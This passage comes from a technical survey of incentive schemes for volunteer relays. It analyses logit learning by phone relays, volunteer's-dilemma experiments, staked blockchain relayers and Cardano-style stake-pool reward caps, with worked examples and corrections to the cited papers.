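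The relays also have to trust the source. In the example with promises of 1.50 and 3, a source that told both relays they were first would pay only 1.50 per message, and neither relay could detect the lie from a single message. An honest promise only covers an owner's cost, so the source would probably have to add a margin. Adding 5 per cent to the carrying part of each promise would raise the total for four phones from 4 to 4.20 and give each owner an average gain of 0.05.

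## Relays that learn by trial

In the earlier cases, a relay had to calculate its chance of winning or trust a source that did. That calculation requires knowing how many other relays there are, how often they meet people and what relaying costs them. A phone at a festival has almost none of this information, but it can record when it was active and whether it got paid. Chahin and colleagues give relays a rule for learning from that record, and prove that it leads to an approximate version of the mixed equilibrium. The proof covers only relays that respond so weakly to what they learn that the reward hardly affects how many take part. Relays that respond strongly tend to split into some that regularly take part and others that regularly don't.

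### The learning rule

Each relay keeps two estimates: x_A, its payoff in a round when it is active, and x_S, its payoff when it is silent. Both start at zero, and a round lasts as long as a message stays useful. At the start of each round, the relay becomes active with probability

p = e^(βx_A) / (e^(βx_A) + e^(βx_S)).

This is the logit choice rule, and β sets how strongly the relay responds to a difference between its estimates. When β is zero, the relay chooses each action with probability 0.5. As β grows, it chooses the action with the higher estimate more often. If the estimate for being active is higher by 0.5, the relay is active with probability 0.52 when β is 0.17 and 0.99 when β is 10.

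After the round, the relay updates the estimate for the action it took and leaves the other alone:

new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × payoff just received.

The step size γ shrinks over time, for example as 1/k in round k. Suppose a phone has a cost of 1, a reward of 5.95 and an estimate of 0.60 for being active. If it is active in round 4 and loses the race, its payoff of −1 lowers the estimate to 0.20, while a win would raise it to 1.69. In round 100, the same results would move the estimate only to 0.58 or 0.64. The steps must shrink slowly enough for relays to correct early mistakes, but fast enough for luck to average out.

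How much a relay has to observe depends on the payoff for staying silent. If that payoff is zero, a silent relay knows it without asking anyone. Under the zero-sum payoff, a silent relay would have to find out how well the active ones were doing. Chahin and colleagues suggest that it ask its neighbours for their success rates, so it would no longer learn from its own record alone.

The stopping test can end learning too early when silence is worth zero. A relay stops learning once neither estimate changes by more than a small amount in a round. If it happens to be silent in the first round, it receives zero and both estimates stay at zero. It would then stop learning immediately and forward each later message with probability one half. A designer could avoid this by running the rule for a fixed number of rounds.

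### What the guarantee covers

The convergence proof requires β to be less than 1/(n_s r), where n_s is the number of sources and r is the reward each one offers. A relay's expected payoff depends on how often the other relays are active, which depends on their estimates. If changing the estimates always changes expected payoffs by a smaller amount, errors shrink from round to round and the estimates can settle at only one point. A small β ensures this by making relays' choices insensitive to their estimates.

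The condition also keeps those choices close to random. Silence is worth zero and a relay can earn at most n_s r in a round, so the two estimates differ by at most n_s r. The condition therefore keeps β times the difference below 1, and the logit rule then gives each option a probability between 0.27 and 0.73.

The paper's simulations do not satisfy this condition. The 40 identical relays settle at a probability of 0.35, and the two classes with proportional rewards settle at 0.78, which is outside the permitted range. Chahin and colleagues let β go to infinity so that the relays can reach the Nash equilibrium. At the largest β that the proof allows, about 20 of the 40 relays in each group would end up active, although the targets were 15 and 30.

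The ten phones show the same bias towards a probability of one half. At a reward of 5.95 and β = 1/r = 0.168, the learning rule settles where each phone is active with probability 0.496, so about five phones are active on average when the target is four. The source gets more deliveries than it needs, and a phone loses about 0.09 on average each time it is active. If the target were seven or eight, too few phones would be active.

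Changing the reward barely helps, since a higher reward requires a lower β. With β set to 1/r, raising the reward from 2 to 100 only raises the average number of active phones from 4.2 to 5.3. Phones are active at a reward of 2 even though that reward would not cover the cost of a phone with no competitors.

Chahin and colleagues also give a bound, ε, on how much a relay could still gain by changing its behaviour once learning has settled:

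ε = (1 + H)/β,

where H measures the randomness of the relay's choice and lies between 0 and 0.69. The bound is therefore at least 1/β, which under the condition on β is more than the whole reward. No relay can ever gain that much by switching, so every possible pattern of behaviour satisfies it. The 1 in the formula is unnecessary, because it comes from a term that is the same whatever the relay does. Without it, the bound for the ten phones could still be as high as 4.1, four times the cost of relaying.

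The phones come much closer to equilibrium than the bound suggests, since none could gain more than 0.05 per message by changing its behaviour. But the number of active phones is off by a quarter, because one extra competitor changes each phone's payoff so little that quite different numbers of relays can result from nearly optimal choices.

There is also a gap in the convergence proof, which follows the effect of changing one relay's estimates at a time, although a relay's payoff depends on all the others at once. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, had already analysed the same learning rule for drivers choosing between roads. The relay game fits their model if being active is a road that slows down with traffic and silence is a road with a fixed travel time. For N identical players, they prove convergence from any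 starting point if

(N − 1)βδ < 2,

where δ is the largest effect that one extra user can have on a payoff.

This condition gets stricter as players are added, whereas the limit in Chahin and colleagues' proof does not depend on N. For the ten phones, this condition is the looser of the two, allowing β up to about 1.07. For 40 identical relays that meet as often as those in the simulations, it allows β only up to 0.16/r, about a sixth of the other limit. Cominetti and colleagues also prove that any number of identical players have a single resting point whenever βδ is below 2, and that learning returns to it from nearby. In their simulations, learning also reached it from farther away. Chahin and colleagues' condition is therefore probably safe for identical relays, although their proof does not establish this.

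### When relays respond more strongly

If phones can use a larger β, the resting point where they all behave alike moves closer to the target. The table shows this shift for the ten phones at a reward of 5.95.

| β | Chance that a given phone is active | Average number active | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.168 | 0.496 | 5.0 | 0.755 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 4.8 | 0.742 |
| 10 | 0.428 | 4.3 | 0.699 |
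| 35 | 0.410 | 4.1 | 0.683 |

The average approaches four, as it should, but this resting point becomes unstable when β rises slightly above 35. To see why, suppose there are two phones, each with a cost of 1, and the reward is 1.33. A phone that is active alone always wins, and if both are active, each wins half the time. In the mixed equilibrium, each phone is active half the time.

Suppose a lucky run raises the first phone's probability of being active slightly, say to 0.51. The second phone then wins less often, so its probability falls by 0.01 × β/6. If β is 3, it falls by 0.005, which raises the first phone's by only 0.0025, and the disturbance dies out. If β is 10, each response is larger than the one before it, and the probabilities diverge until one phone is active 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent.

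Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, prove that this is the general pattern for two identical drivers and two roads. When the resting point where both drivers behave alike becomes unstable, two stable resting points appear where they behave differently from each other. From almost any starting point, the average path of learning leads to a resting point.

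A designer might therefore aim for a β between 10 and 35, large enough for accuracy but small enough to keep the work shared. But even with a β of 10, a phone can almost stop volunteering after one bad result. If the step size is 1/k, the first payoff replaces the initial estimate. A phone that loses in the first round then has an estimate of −1 for being active and volunteers again only once in about 22,000 messages. About five of the ten phones are active in that round and at most one can win, so most of those five would drop out before learning anything useful. A longer period of random trials at the start would help, but the phones' owners would bear the losses from those trials.

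### Regular participants and regular abstainers

The tendency to divide into two groups does not depend on the details of the logit rule. Duffy and Hopkins prove this for market entry games under two other models of learning. In the first, players add up the payoffs each action has brought them and choose each action with probability proportional to its total. In the second, they also count the payoff they would have received from the action they did not take, and choose by a logit rule. The first model always leads to a pure equilibrium if the market's capacity is not a whole number, and the second leads close to one if β is large.

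Their explanation is that every mixed equilibrium of the game is a saddle point. Play can approach it from some directions, but the slightest deviation in other directions leads to an outcome where some players always enter and the rest never do. Players may therefore seem to be learning the mixed equilibrium for a long time before they leave it.

Whitehead (2008) likewise concludes in *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* that if people learn by reinforcement whether to go to the bar in Santa Fe, the population eventually splits into those who always go and those who almost never do.

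Not every learning process has this effect. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* compares several in the minority game and finds that their predictions differ considerably. Kets describes one that physicists have studied in detail. Each player receives a few randomly chosen rules, each prescribing an action for every possible sequence of recent winning sides. Players track how well each of their rules would have done and tend to follow the best one. They end up in groups whose rules prescribe opposite actions, so their choices largely cancel out. Choosing between rules with some randomness improves the result for the players as a whole. Relays could not easily copy this method because they would all need to know how crowded the previous rounds had been.

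Kets reports that in early experiments with people, groups playing market entry games quickly reached what the literature calls a "magical" degree of coordination, with total entry close to the equilibrium number. Yet the individuals did not play equilibrium strategies. Some consistently entered or stayed out, while others kept switching.

Duffy and Hopkins suspected that those experiments had been too short or too changeable for players to sort themselves. Erev and Rapoport's lasted twenty rounds. Another, by Rapoport and others, lasted a hundred, but the capacity kept changing, which changed the equilibrium. Duffy and Hopkins therefore kept the game fixed in their experiment and had three groups of six students play it under each of three information conditions.

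The table includes an index of how unequally the six students in a group shared the entries. The index is 0 if all six enter equally often and 0.67 if the same two always enter, as in a pure equilibrium.

| What students saw after each round | Average entrants in the last ten rounds, by group | Inequality of entry, all rounds | Inequality of entry, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 1.1, 1.9, 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
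| Also how many entered | 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Also who entered | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The experiment in the first row is the closest to relaying. The students did not know the payoff formula or that they were playing against other people, but by the end they had come most of the way to a pure equilibrium. In one group, one student entered in all of the last ten rounds, another in eight and a third in one, while the other three never entered.

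Showing students who had entered sped up the sorting, which neither learning model predicts. Telling them the payoff formula and the number of entrants had no such effect. Duffy and Hopkins suggest that some students may have wanted a reputation for entering, so that others would give way. In one group, three students competed for the two profitable places, and their average payoff fell to 6.20 dollars over ten rounds before one of them gave up.

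While the students were learning, the average payoff over the hundred rounds was also below the 8 dollars that a student could have had by never entering, and this was true in all nine groups. If phones learned this way, their owners would lose battery charge instead of money.

Phones would probably also learn more slowly than the students. If a message stays useful for an hour, a hundred rounds take more than four days, and most festivals are over by then. A phone's payoffs are noisier too. A student who entered along with one other person received the same payoff every time, whereas each of four active phones wins only about 18 per cent of the time. Even after 1,400 active rounds at a reward of 5.95, a phone's average payoff would have a standard error of 0.06, about as large as the gain the phone would have to detect with four phones active, or the loss with five.

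This noise comes from paying only the winner, and a wider reward window would not remove it. A source could reduce it by paying smaller rewards on many messages at once, as in the earlier example with twenty sources. A phone would then learn from twenty results per round instead of one.

### Letting the source learn too

A source that sees too few deliveries can simply offer more. *A Distributed Satisfactory Content Delivery Scheme for QoS Provisioning* turns this into a learning rule for the source:

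new reward = old reward + step × (target delivery rate − estimated delivery rate).

The source keeps the reward between zero and a fixed maximum. The paper calls the goal a satisfaction equilibrium, in which the delivery rate is at or above the minimum and no relay can do better by changing its choice. Many combinations of reward and behaviour qualify. The paper uses the term "efficient" for the one that only just meets the minimum, because the source then has no reason to change its offer.

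One advantage is that the source can correct for errors in its model. The paper's formula for how often relays must accept the message double-counts the chance that a relay meets the source. For the ten phones and a delivery target of 70.7 per cent, it gives an acceptance probability of 0.69 when 0.44 is enough. The source would recruit far too many phones if it relied on the formula, but if it adjusted its reward to actual deliveries, it would offer less when they exceeded the target.

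The relays in this scheme learn by a different rule. Each one estimates its payoff from accepting and from refusing, then multiplies its current probability of each action by a factor that grows with that action's estimate. In a simulation with seven relays, each relay ended up always accepting or always refusing. With three relays, all of them settled on the same probability of accepting, which depended on the source's target. Under this rule, a relay whose probability of accepting reaches zero can never accept again, because any factor times zero is still zero. If the regular participants then left the festival, even the source's maximum reward would not attract the relays that had stopped accepting.

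An unattainable target has the same effect on the reward. The three-relay simulation includes a target of 85 per cent, but at the stated meeting rate three relays that accept every message deliver only 83 per cent. The source would raise its offer to the maximum and then pay that amount for every delivery. A real source would need a way to detect when a higher reward no longer increases deliveries.

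Adjusting the reward could also correct the bias in the logit rule, but the relays would then lose on average. Suppose the ten phones use a β of 1. At a reward of 5.95, they deliver 74 per cent of messages, so a source that wants 70.7 per cent would lower the reward to about 4.62. The break-even reward for that delivery rate is 6.18, so each phone would lose an average of 0.25 every time it was active. The source would meet its target only because the phones kept volunteering at a loss. If owners noticed the loss and uninstalled the software, the source would have to recruit new owners who were unaware of it.

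To adjust its reward, the source also needs feedback on which messages arrived, but Chahin and colleagues designed their scheme to work without it. If the destination can send reports back, even late ones, the source can average over many messages. It needs many because the delivery rates are close, at 71 per cent with four active phones and 78 per cent with five. After a hundred messages, the measured rate still has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the source could easily mistake five active phones for four.

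## Blockchain relayers: making sure that at least one acts

The phone schemes had to work without anyone seeing which relays were active, whereas on a blockchain the difficulty is that everyone can see. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its entries are permanent, so an observer can study an address for years and often work out who controls it. To protect the sender, some applications have a relay, which developers call a relayer, submit the user's message so that the ledger shows only the relayer's address. Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where payments came from, uses relayers.

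Most of these systems depend on a single relay. If it goes offline, messages stop, and anyone who watches it may be able to match its activity to particular users. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Blockchain Relayers*, Jebari, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2026) propose sending each message to N relays, any of which may upload it to the ledger. One upload is enough and a second wastes a fee, but if no relay uploads the message, it is lost.

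### Why the first relay gets no prize

A winner-only reward worked for phones because delivering first depended on chance meetings. On a blockchain, the winner would tend to be the relay that received the message first, so its address would reveal something about where the message started. The relays would also gain by slowing one another down.

Jebari and colleagues therefore pay every relay the same reward, b, if any relay uploads. Each relay deposits a stake with a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. If no relay uploads before the deadline, the contract takes a penalty, p, from every stake. The relay whose upload is accepted pays a fee, c_f. The contract rejects any later uploads, and the relays that sent them pay a smaller fee, c_l.

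| What happens | Payoff to the relay |
|---|---|
| It uploads and its upload is accepted | b − c_f |
| It uploads and its upload is rejected | b − c_l |
| It stays silent and another relay uploads | b |
| Nobody uploads | −p |

This is the volunteer's dilemma with a fine for failure. The game has N pure equilibria, in each of which one relay always uploads and the others never do, but any of these would bring back the single relay that the design is meant to replace. Jebari and colleagues want the mixed equilibrium, in which every relay uploads with the same probability. Chahin and colleagues wanted phones to mix so that they would share the work equally, while the purpose here is anonymity: an observer who sees an upload should find every relay equally likely to be its source.

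### The upload probability

Let q be the probability that each relay uploads. A relay's upload changes the outcome only if none of the other N − 1 relays uploads, in which case it turns a loss of p into a gain of b. The expected benefit of uploading is therefore (b + p)(1 − q)^(N−1).

The expected cost is c_l plus the extra fee, c_f − c_l, if the relay's upload is the accepted one. The contract accepts an upload with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and Nq relays upload on average, so each uploader's chance of being accepted is [1 − (1 − q)^N]/(Nq). In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

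(b + p)(1 − q)^(N−1) = c_l + (c_f − c_l) × [1 − (1 − q)^N]/(Nq).

Jebari and colleagues prove that exactly one value of q between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition.

If both fees equal c, the right-hand side is c. Suppose there are five relays, b and p are each 100, and both fees are 50. Then (1 − q)^4 = 50/200, so each relay is silent with probability 0.707. The chance that all five are silent, which Jebari and colleagues call the outage probability, is 0.707^5, or about 0.177. At least two relays upload 46 per cent of the time, so wasted fees are more common than lost messages.

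If a rejected upload costs 1 instead of 50, a relay risks less by uploading, and the outage probability falls to about 0.066. The table shows the effect of changing the fee for an accepted upload, with b and p still at 100 and c_l at 1. The last column gives the highest expected payoffs that Jebari and colleagues report, and the other figures come from solving the equation above.

| Fee for the accepted upload (c_f) | Chance that each of ten relays uploads | Outage, ten relays | Outage, very many relays | Highest expected payoff, as a share of b |
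|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 | 3.2% | 4.1% | 91.65% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 8.4% | 10.1% | 79.49% |
| 75 | 0.17 | 15.8% | 18.3% | 63% |

As in the basic volunteer's dilemma, more relays mean more outages, but the increase soon levels off. Beyond about fifteen relays, a designer can add more to hide users in a larger crowd with little loss of reliability. With these penalties, outages stay below 5 per cent only in the first row of the table, although the paper's abstract states that they do so even when transaction costs are high.

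### What the penalty does

The reward and the penalty affect behaviour only through their sum, b + p, so raising the penalty has the same effect on uploading as raising the reward by the same amount. Jebari and colleagues test this with fees of 50 for an accepted upload and 25 for a rejected one. When the penalty is more than five times the reward, outages fall below 5 per cent with five, ten or thirty relays. With thirty relays, raising the penalty from 100 to 500 reduces outages from about 18 per cent to about 5 per cent.

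The relays' expected payoff also rises, from about 63 to 67, even though the penalty is larger. In a mixed equilibrium, a relay has the same expected payoff from always uploading as from mixing, and a relay that always uploads never pays the penalty. The larger penalty therefore affects its payoff only by making the others more likely to upload, which makes the relay less likely to pay the higher fee. If the two fees were equal, the expected payoff would be b − c whatever the penalty.

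This holds only while the other relays are working. If some of them crash, the rest upload no more often than before, so everyone pays the fine more often. In the simulations with a fine of 100, relays start to lose money on average when about 60 per cent of them have stopped uploading. With a fine of 500, this happens at about 40 per cent. A heavy fine therefore makes outages rarer in normal conditions, but relays that did nothing wrong lose more money in a large failure.

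### What the reward costs

Every relay receives b, so the source pays N × b for each successful message. With ten relays and an accepted fee of 25, the average payment is 968, while the relays together spend only about 26 on fees. Jebari and colleagues note that this cost limits how large the set of relays can be.

Much of it is avoidable, because the uploads depend only on the sum of b and p. A reward of 30 and a penalty of 170 would produce the same uploads as 100 and 100, and the source would pay at most 300 per message. Each relay would still expect to gain about 21. But the relays would have to deposit larger stakes and would have less protection against one another's failures. A silent relay expects to gain if three of the other nine are working at the original reward, but it needs six to be working at the lower one.

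Paying silent relays also gives an owner a reason to register several times. The stake discourages this, since every extra identity needs its own deposit. But the owner gets the deposit back if all goes well, and meanwhile each extra identity earns another b for every message. If one owner runs four of the ten relays, an observer who discovers this has fewer than ten suspects.

### Whether the relays would keep mixing

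Jebari and colleagues write that no coalition can improve its collective outcome by abandoning the mixed equilibrium, but their simulations test only coalitions that never upload. Those coalitions do lose, but the appendix contains a counterexample in which all N relays form a coalition and choose one member to upload. With ten relays and an accepted fee of 25, the chosen relay gets 75 and each of the others gets 100. The average is 97.5, compared with 91 under mixing. The chosen relay does worse on that message than it would by mixing, so the relays would have to take turns or compensate it. Relays that handle messages every day could easily arrange this.

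Relays can take turns without harming users' privacy if the turns don't depend on where messages come from, because the uploader's address then reveals nothing about the sender. But each message depends on a single relay, and no other relay steps in if that one fails.

The paper also proves that the mixed equilibrium is stable, but only when all the relays' probabilities move together. If relays adjust separately, they tend to split as the learning phones did, and here that leaves one relay uploading regularly.

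The designer can try to prevent this by shipping software with the right probability built in, as Jebari and colleagues suggest. A relay neither gains nor loses by changing the setting while the others keep theirs. If the contract records only uploads, it would take many messages to detect that a relay had stopped drawing at random.

Another weak point is the model's assumption that all relays decide at once, within a window set by the ledger's block count. If relays can see one another's uploads during that window, each does better to wait, because a silent relay gets the full reward as soon as another acts. They might all wait until the last moment, and some would then miss the deadline. To prevent this, the window would have to be too short for relays to react to one another's uploads.

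The assumption of equal costs matters more here than it did for phones. Jebari and colleagues justify it on the grounds that transactions in the same block face essentially the same fee rate. But an owner may also count legal risk or the trouble of keeping an account funded. Suppose both fees are equal and uploading costs one of the five relays 60 and the others 50. In the fully mixed equilibrium, the costlier relay uploads 38 per cent of the time and each of the others 26 per cent, for the same reason that old phones were more active than new ones. An observer would therefore no longer consider all five equally likely to have uploaded.

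A group can still benefit when its members have different, privately known costs. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) shows that average welfare in such groups always rises with group size, even where the chance of success does not. A large group probably includes somebody who can do the job at low cost.

### Choosing the uploader at random

A public lottery like the one for phones would avoid both outages and duplicate fees. Jebari and colleagues reject it because it needs random numbers that nobody can predict and no single party controls. They consider RANDAO, which generates shared random numbers on a blockchain, vulnerable to prediction. They also mention using calculations that take a fixed time, so that nobody can know the result early, or groups of computers that produce each number jointly, but they think both add too much operational overhead.

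An attacker who could predict which relay would be chosen might bribe it or knock it offline before the message arrived. This is a serious objection for messages that somebody wants to block, but less so for routine ones, where the system could name a backup. If each named relay failed independently 5 per cent of the time, naming two would lose one message in 400, compared with one in 32 for the ten relays in the best row of the earlier table. Mixing saves the designer from having to generate shared randomness, but it loses more messages.

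### Tasks that need several volunteers

A contract might accept a message only after several relays have signed it. If it needs k signatures, a relay's own signature matters only when exactly k − 1 of the others sign. Let U be each relay's benefit from success, c the cost of signing and q the probability that each relay signs. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the condition for a mixed equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike:

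C(N − 1, k − 1) × q^(k−1) × (1 − q)^(N−k) = c/U.

When one volunteer is needed, the left side falls steadily as q rises, so there is a single solution. When more are needed, it rises and then falls, because a signature is unlikely to matter if very few or nearly all of the others sign.

If four of ten relays must sign, a relay's chance of being decisive peaks at 0.273, when each relay signs with probability one third. If signing costs more than 27.3 per cent of the benefit, there is no mixed equilibrium in which all relays sign with the same probability. If it costs 20 per cent, there are two. Each relay signs with probability 0.46 in the first and 0.22 in the second, and the task succeeds 76 and 16 per cent of the time respectively. Whatever signing costs, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a lone signature achieves nothing.

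Nöldeke and Peña prove that, in the best of these equilibria, adding relays lowers both the chance of success and the expected payoff. If the cost of volunteering is high enough, cooperation becomes impossible once the group is large enough. For example, when six volunteers are needed and the cost is a fifth of the benefit, only groups of up to 22 can sustain some volunteering.

### A small pot for the volunteers

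Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2015), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, study how to move people out of the equilibrium where nobody volunteers. In their model, members of a large population meet in random groups, and the choice that pays better gradually becomes more common. Of the two mixed equilibria, the one with more volunteers is stable and the other is a tipping point. In the example with four signatures, a population that starts with fewer than 22 per cent volunteering falls to zero, and one that starts above that settles at 46 per cent.

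The remedy is a fixed pot of money, which the volunteers in each group share equally whether or not the task succeeds. A lone volunteer takes the whole pot, so it is no longer stable for nobody to volunteer once the pot exceeds one person's cost of volunteering, however many volunteers the task needs.

A pot only slightly above that level is of little use, because the relays can settle at a new equilibrium with very few volunteers. In the example, a pot worth 1.1 times one relay's cost can leave each relay signing about 2 per cent of the time, so four almost never sign together. This low equilibrium disappears when the pot reaches about 1.23 times the cost. At 1.25 times the cost, the only stable outcome is for each relay to sign 51 per cent of the time, and the task succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The pot is much smaller than the cost of four signatures because, once enough relays take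 part, they are motivated mostly by the benefit of success.

Chen and colleagues also find hysteresis, which means that the outcome depends on the path taken to reach it. As a group grows, volunteering rises slowly and then jumps to a high level, where it stays even if the group shrinks back. This is partly because they set the pot as a fixed fraction of what it would cost for everyone to volunteer, so a larger group has a larger pot to share.

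A cheaper policy may be possible under the same model. In the signature example, the high equilibrium is stable even without a pot, so a source could pay one only until signing became common. A run of departures might later take the number of signing relays below the tipping point, and the source would have to pay again.

Chen and colleagues give the highest cost at which volunteering can persist without a reward as (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the benefit. Designers should not use this formula, because it gives the share of volunteers at which the two mixed equilibria merge. In the paper's main example, where ten volunteers are needed out of twenty (k = 10, N = 20), the formula gives 47 per cent, whereas the condition from Nöldeke and Peña gives 18 per cent.

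Volunteers can be paid even when the task fails only if the payer can see who volunteered. This is possible on a blockchain because it records every signature, but a source of phone messages cannot see who volunteered.

### What people do when several are needed

In the laboratory, people fall into the trap less often than the theory allows. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) had groups of four play the game with one, two, three or four contributors needed. Contributing always cost 40 per cent of the benefit, but two members of each group had twice the stakes of the other two. Groups changed every round, and each threshold lasted eight rounds. The table gives the results for 80 subjects. The equilibrium shown is the best one in which everyone behaves alike, and the last column shows how often groups would succeed if members chose independently at the observed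 rates.

| Contributors needed | Equilibrium rate | Observed rate, small stakes | Observed rate, large stakes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 36% |

Bolle and Spiller print 0.76 for the third equilibrium rate, but their own formula gives 0.78.

People contributed more when the task needed more contributors, but not enough to keep the success rate from falling. Experience helped in the hardest case, when all four were needed. In the second half of those sessions, 90 per cent contributed, which would bring the success rate to about 66 per cent. People were also more likely to contribute if their choice had been decisive in the previous round, even though they were now in a different group. A relay's software could notify its owner when a signature had been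 decisive.

Bolle and Spiller estimate that about half of play in the later rounds followed the best symmetric equilibrium. Only about 4 per cent followed a strategy of never contributing, and another 17 per cent followed one of always contributing, even when one contributor was enough.

Their later paper, *Cooperation against all predictions*, is less favourable to equilibrium theory. In four versions of the game that needed all four players to cooperate, cooperation rates were between 70.3 and 99.7 per cent, although three well-known theories for choosing among equilibria predicted no cooperation. Behaviour also differed clearly from those theories' predictions when the threshold was lower. People's willingness to cooperate is somewhat encouraging for a designer, who should still measure participation instead of calculating it.

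It seems easier to predict that higher rewards will increase cooperation than to predict by how much. In an experiment on collective action, Anauati reports that cooperation rose when success paid more, both to everyone and to those who had contributed. Higher payoffs also made subjects expect more cooperation from others, which would help a group get past a tipping point.

### When volunteers lower one another's costs

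So far each volunteer's cost has been fixed, except that a rejected upload has a lower fee. If rejected uploads were free, k uploaders would together pay one fee, c_f, and each would be equally likely to pay it, so the expected cost to each would be c_f/k. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) studies a model with the same expected cost, in which volunteers split the cost equally.

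In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, costs fall much faster. If the benefit is 1 and a lone volunteer's cost is c, each of k volunteers bears a cost of c^k. With c at 0.2, the cost per volunteer is 0.2 for one volunteer, 0.04 for two and 0.008 for three, so even the total cost falls as more join. The paper's examples include whistleblowers, who are harder to punish when several come forward.

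With c still at 0.2, the chance that nobody volunteers in the mixed equilibrium falls from 0.23 per cent with two players to 0.11 per cent with ten, whereas in the standard game it would rise from 4 per cent to 17 per cent. The synergy has to be strong for larger groups to fail less often. With c at 0.5, the chance of failure still rises from 11 per cent with two players to 23 per cent with ten.

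A mixed equilibrium can also give a higher total payoff than a pure one. With two players and c at 0.2, the total is 1.80 if only one volunteers. In the mixed equilibrium, each volunteers 95 per cent of the time and the total is 1.90. The total is higher because both usually volunteer, which costs less here than one volunteering alone. With two players, the mixed equilibrium does better whenever c is below about 0.38.

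Blockchain relays do not have synergies this strong, because every extra upload adds a fee to the total. But when late uploads are cheap, having everyone act may still be worthwhile. In *On the repeated volunteer’s dilemma with equal cost sharing*, Amir, Liu and colleagues similarly judge it best for all members of a group that meets repeatedly to volunteer, based on efficiency, fairness and how easily the group can sustain cooperation.

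If all ten relays uploaded every message, with fees of 25 and 1, the total cost would be 34 per message, compared with 26 under mixing, but no message would be lost through free-riding. Universal uploading is not an equilibrium under the rules of Jebari and colleagues, because a relay that doesn't upload receives the same reward without paying a fee. But the contract could pay only the relays that upload. A reward of 26 would cover the fee even for a relay that uploaded alone, so each relay would upload whatever it expected the others to do. The source would pay 260 per message instead of 968, and each relay would be equally likely to have its upload accepted. However, the contract would have to record late uploads instead of rejecting them, which would raise their cost, and the ledger would have to carry ten transactions per message.

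## Mix networks and stake pools: paying for a set number of operators

Jebari and colleagues take the number of blockchain relays as given. Two working systems instead let anyone register and include a target number of operators in the payment formula. Cardano, a blockchain, uses this kind of formula to pay the people who keep its ledger. Nym, a network that hides who is talking to whom, has adapted Cardano's formula.

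### Stake and delegation

On Cardano, an operator's chance of adding the next block of entries to the ledger depends on its stake, which is the amount of ada, Cardano's currency, that backs it. A server costs about the same to run however much stake it has, so most holders of ada would rather back someone else's than run their own. The University of Edinburgh's *Pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in Cardano rewards scheme* (2022) describes a pool as an operator, who runs the server, and delegators, who assign it their stake in exchange for a share of the rewards. The operator's own stake in the pool is called its pledge. Operators correspond to active relays and delegators to silent ones, although delegators, unlike silent relays, decide which operators succeed.

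*Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues, 2018) proves that dividing a fixed reward, R, in proportion to each pool's stake never leads to more than one pool, because a larger pool spreads the operator's cost over more stake. In the paper's simulations of 100 stakeholders, all the stake ended up in one pool after about 100 moves, even when ten equal pools had shared it at the start.

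### How a cap produces equal pools

Their remedy is to stop rewarding stake above a cap. If the target number of pools is k, the cap is 1/k of all stake, and a pool that reaches it is full. A pool with a share σ of all stake, of which the operator owns λ, receives

R/(1 + α) × [σ + αλ × k(σ − λ(1 − kσ))],

where σ and λ count only up to 1/k, and α sets the size of the bonus for the operator's own stake. For a full pool, this simplifies to R/(1 + α) × (1/k + αλ). The operator first recovers its cost, then takes a percentage of what remains, called its margin. All the stake in the pool, including the operator's, shares the rest in proportion.

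Suppose R is 100, the target is two pools and there is no own-stake bonus. The table shows what a holder of 1 per cent of all stake earns in a pool with a cost of 10 and no margin.

| Pool's share of all stake | Earnings without a cap | Earnings with a cap at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Until a pool reaches its cap, new delegators help the existing ones by sharing the cost. Beyond the cap, the same reward is divided among more people, so delegators earn more by moving to a pool with room. If all stake is in pools and no pool is over its cap, the stake exactly fills k pools.

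The cap is not enough if delegators look only at a pool's present size. A new pool with 5 per cent of the stake receives 5, which does not cover its operator's cost, so its delegators get nothing and would do better even in an overfull pool that pays 0.40. Brünjes and colleagues therefore assume that delegators judge each pool by what it would pay once full, and expect the k most attractive pools to fill. This foresight also limits margins. If delegators never moved, every operator would take a margin of 100 per cent.

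### Which operators win places

An operator's potential profit is the reward of a full pool minus the operator's cost. Brünjes and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which the k operators with the highest potential profits each run a full pool and everyone else delegates. Each of these operators sets its margin so that its delegators earn what the best excluded operator could offer if it took no margin.

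Suppose four people could run the two pools, and the bonus is still zero. A full pool receives 50.

| Operator's cost | Potential profit | Margin | Operator's extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| 14 | 36 | 17% | 6 |
| 20 | 30 | No pool | 0 |
| 26 | 24 | No pool | 0 |

Each pool has 30 left to share in proportion to stake, so 1 per cent of all stake earns 0.60 in either pool. If the lowest-cost operator raised its margin above 25 per cent, delegators would expect the third operator to replace it.

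Each winner's cost and extra gain add up to 20, the cost of the cheapest operator left out. This is the same price rule as in the sealed-bid auction for phones, and it is why operators gain nothing by misstating their costs. Here, though, delegators pick the winners by choosing where to put their stake, so nobody collects bids.

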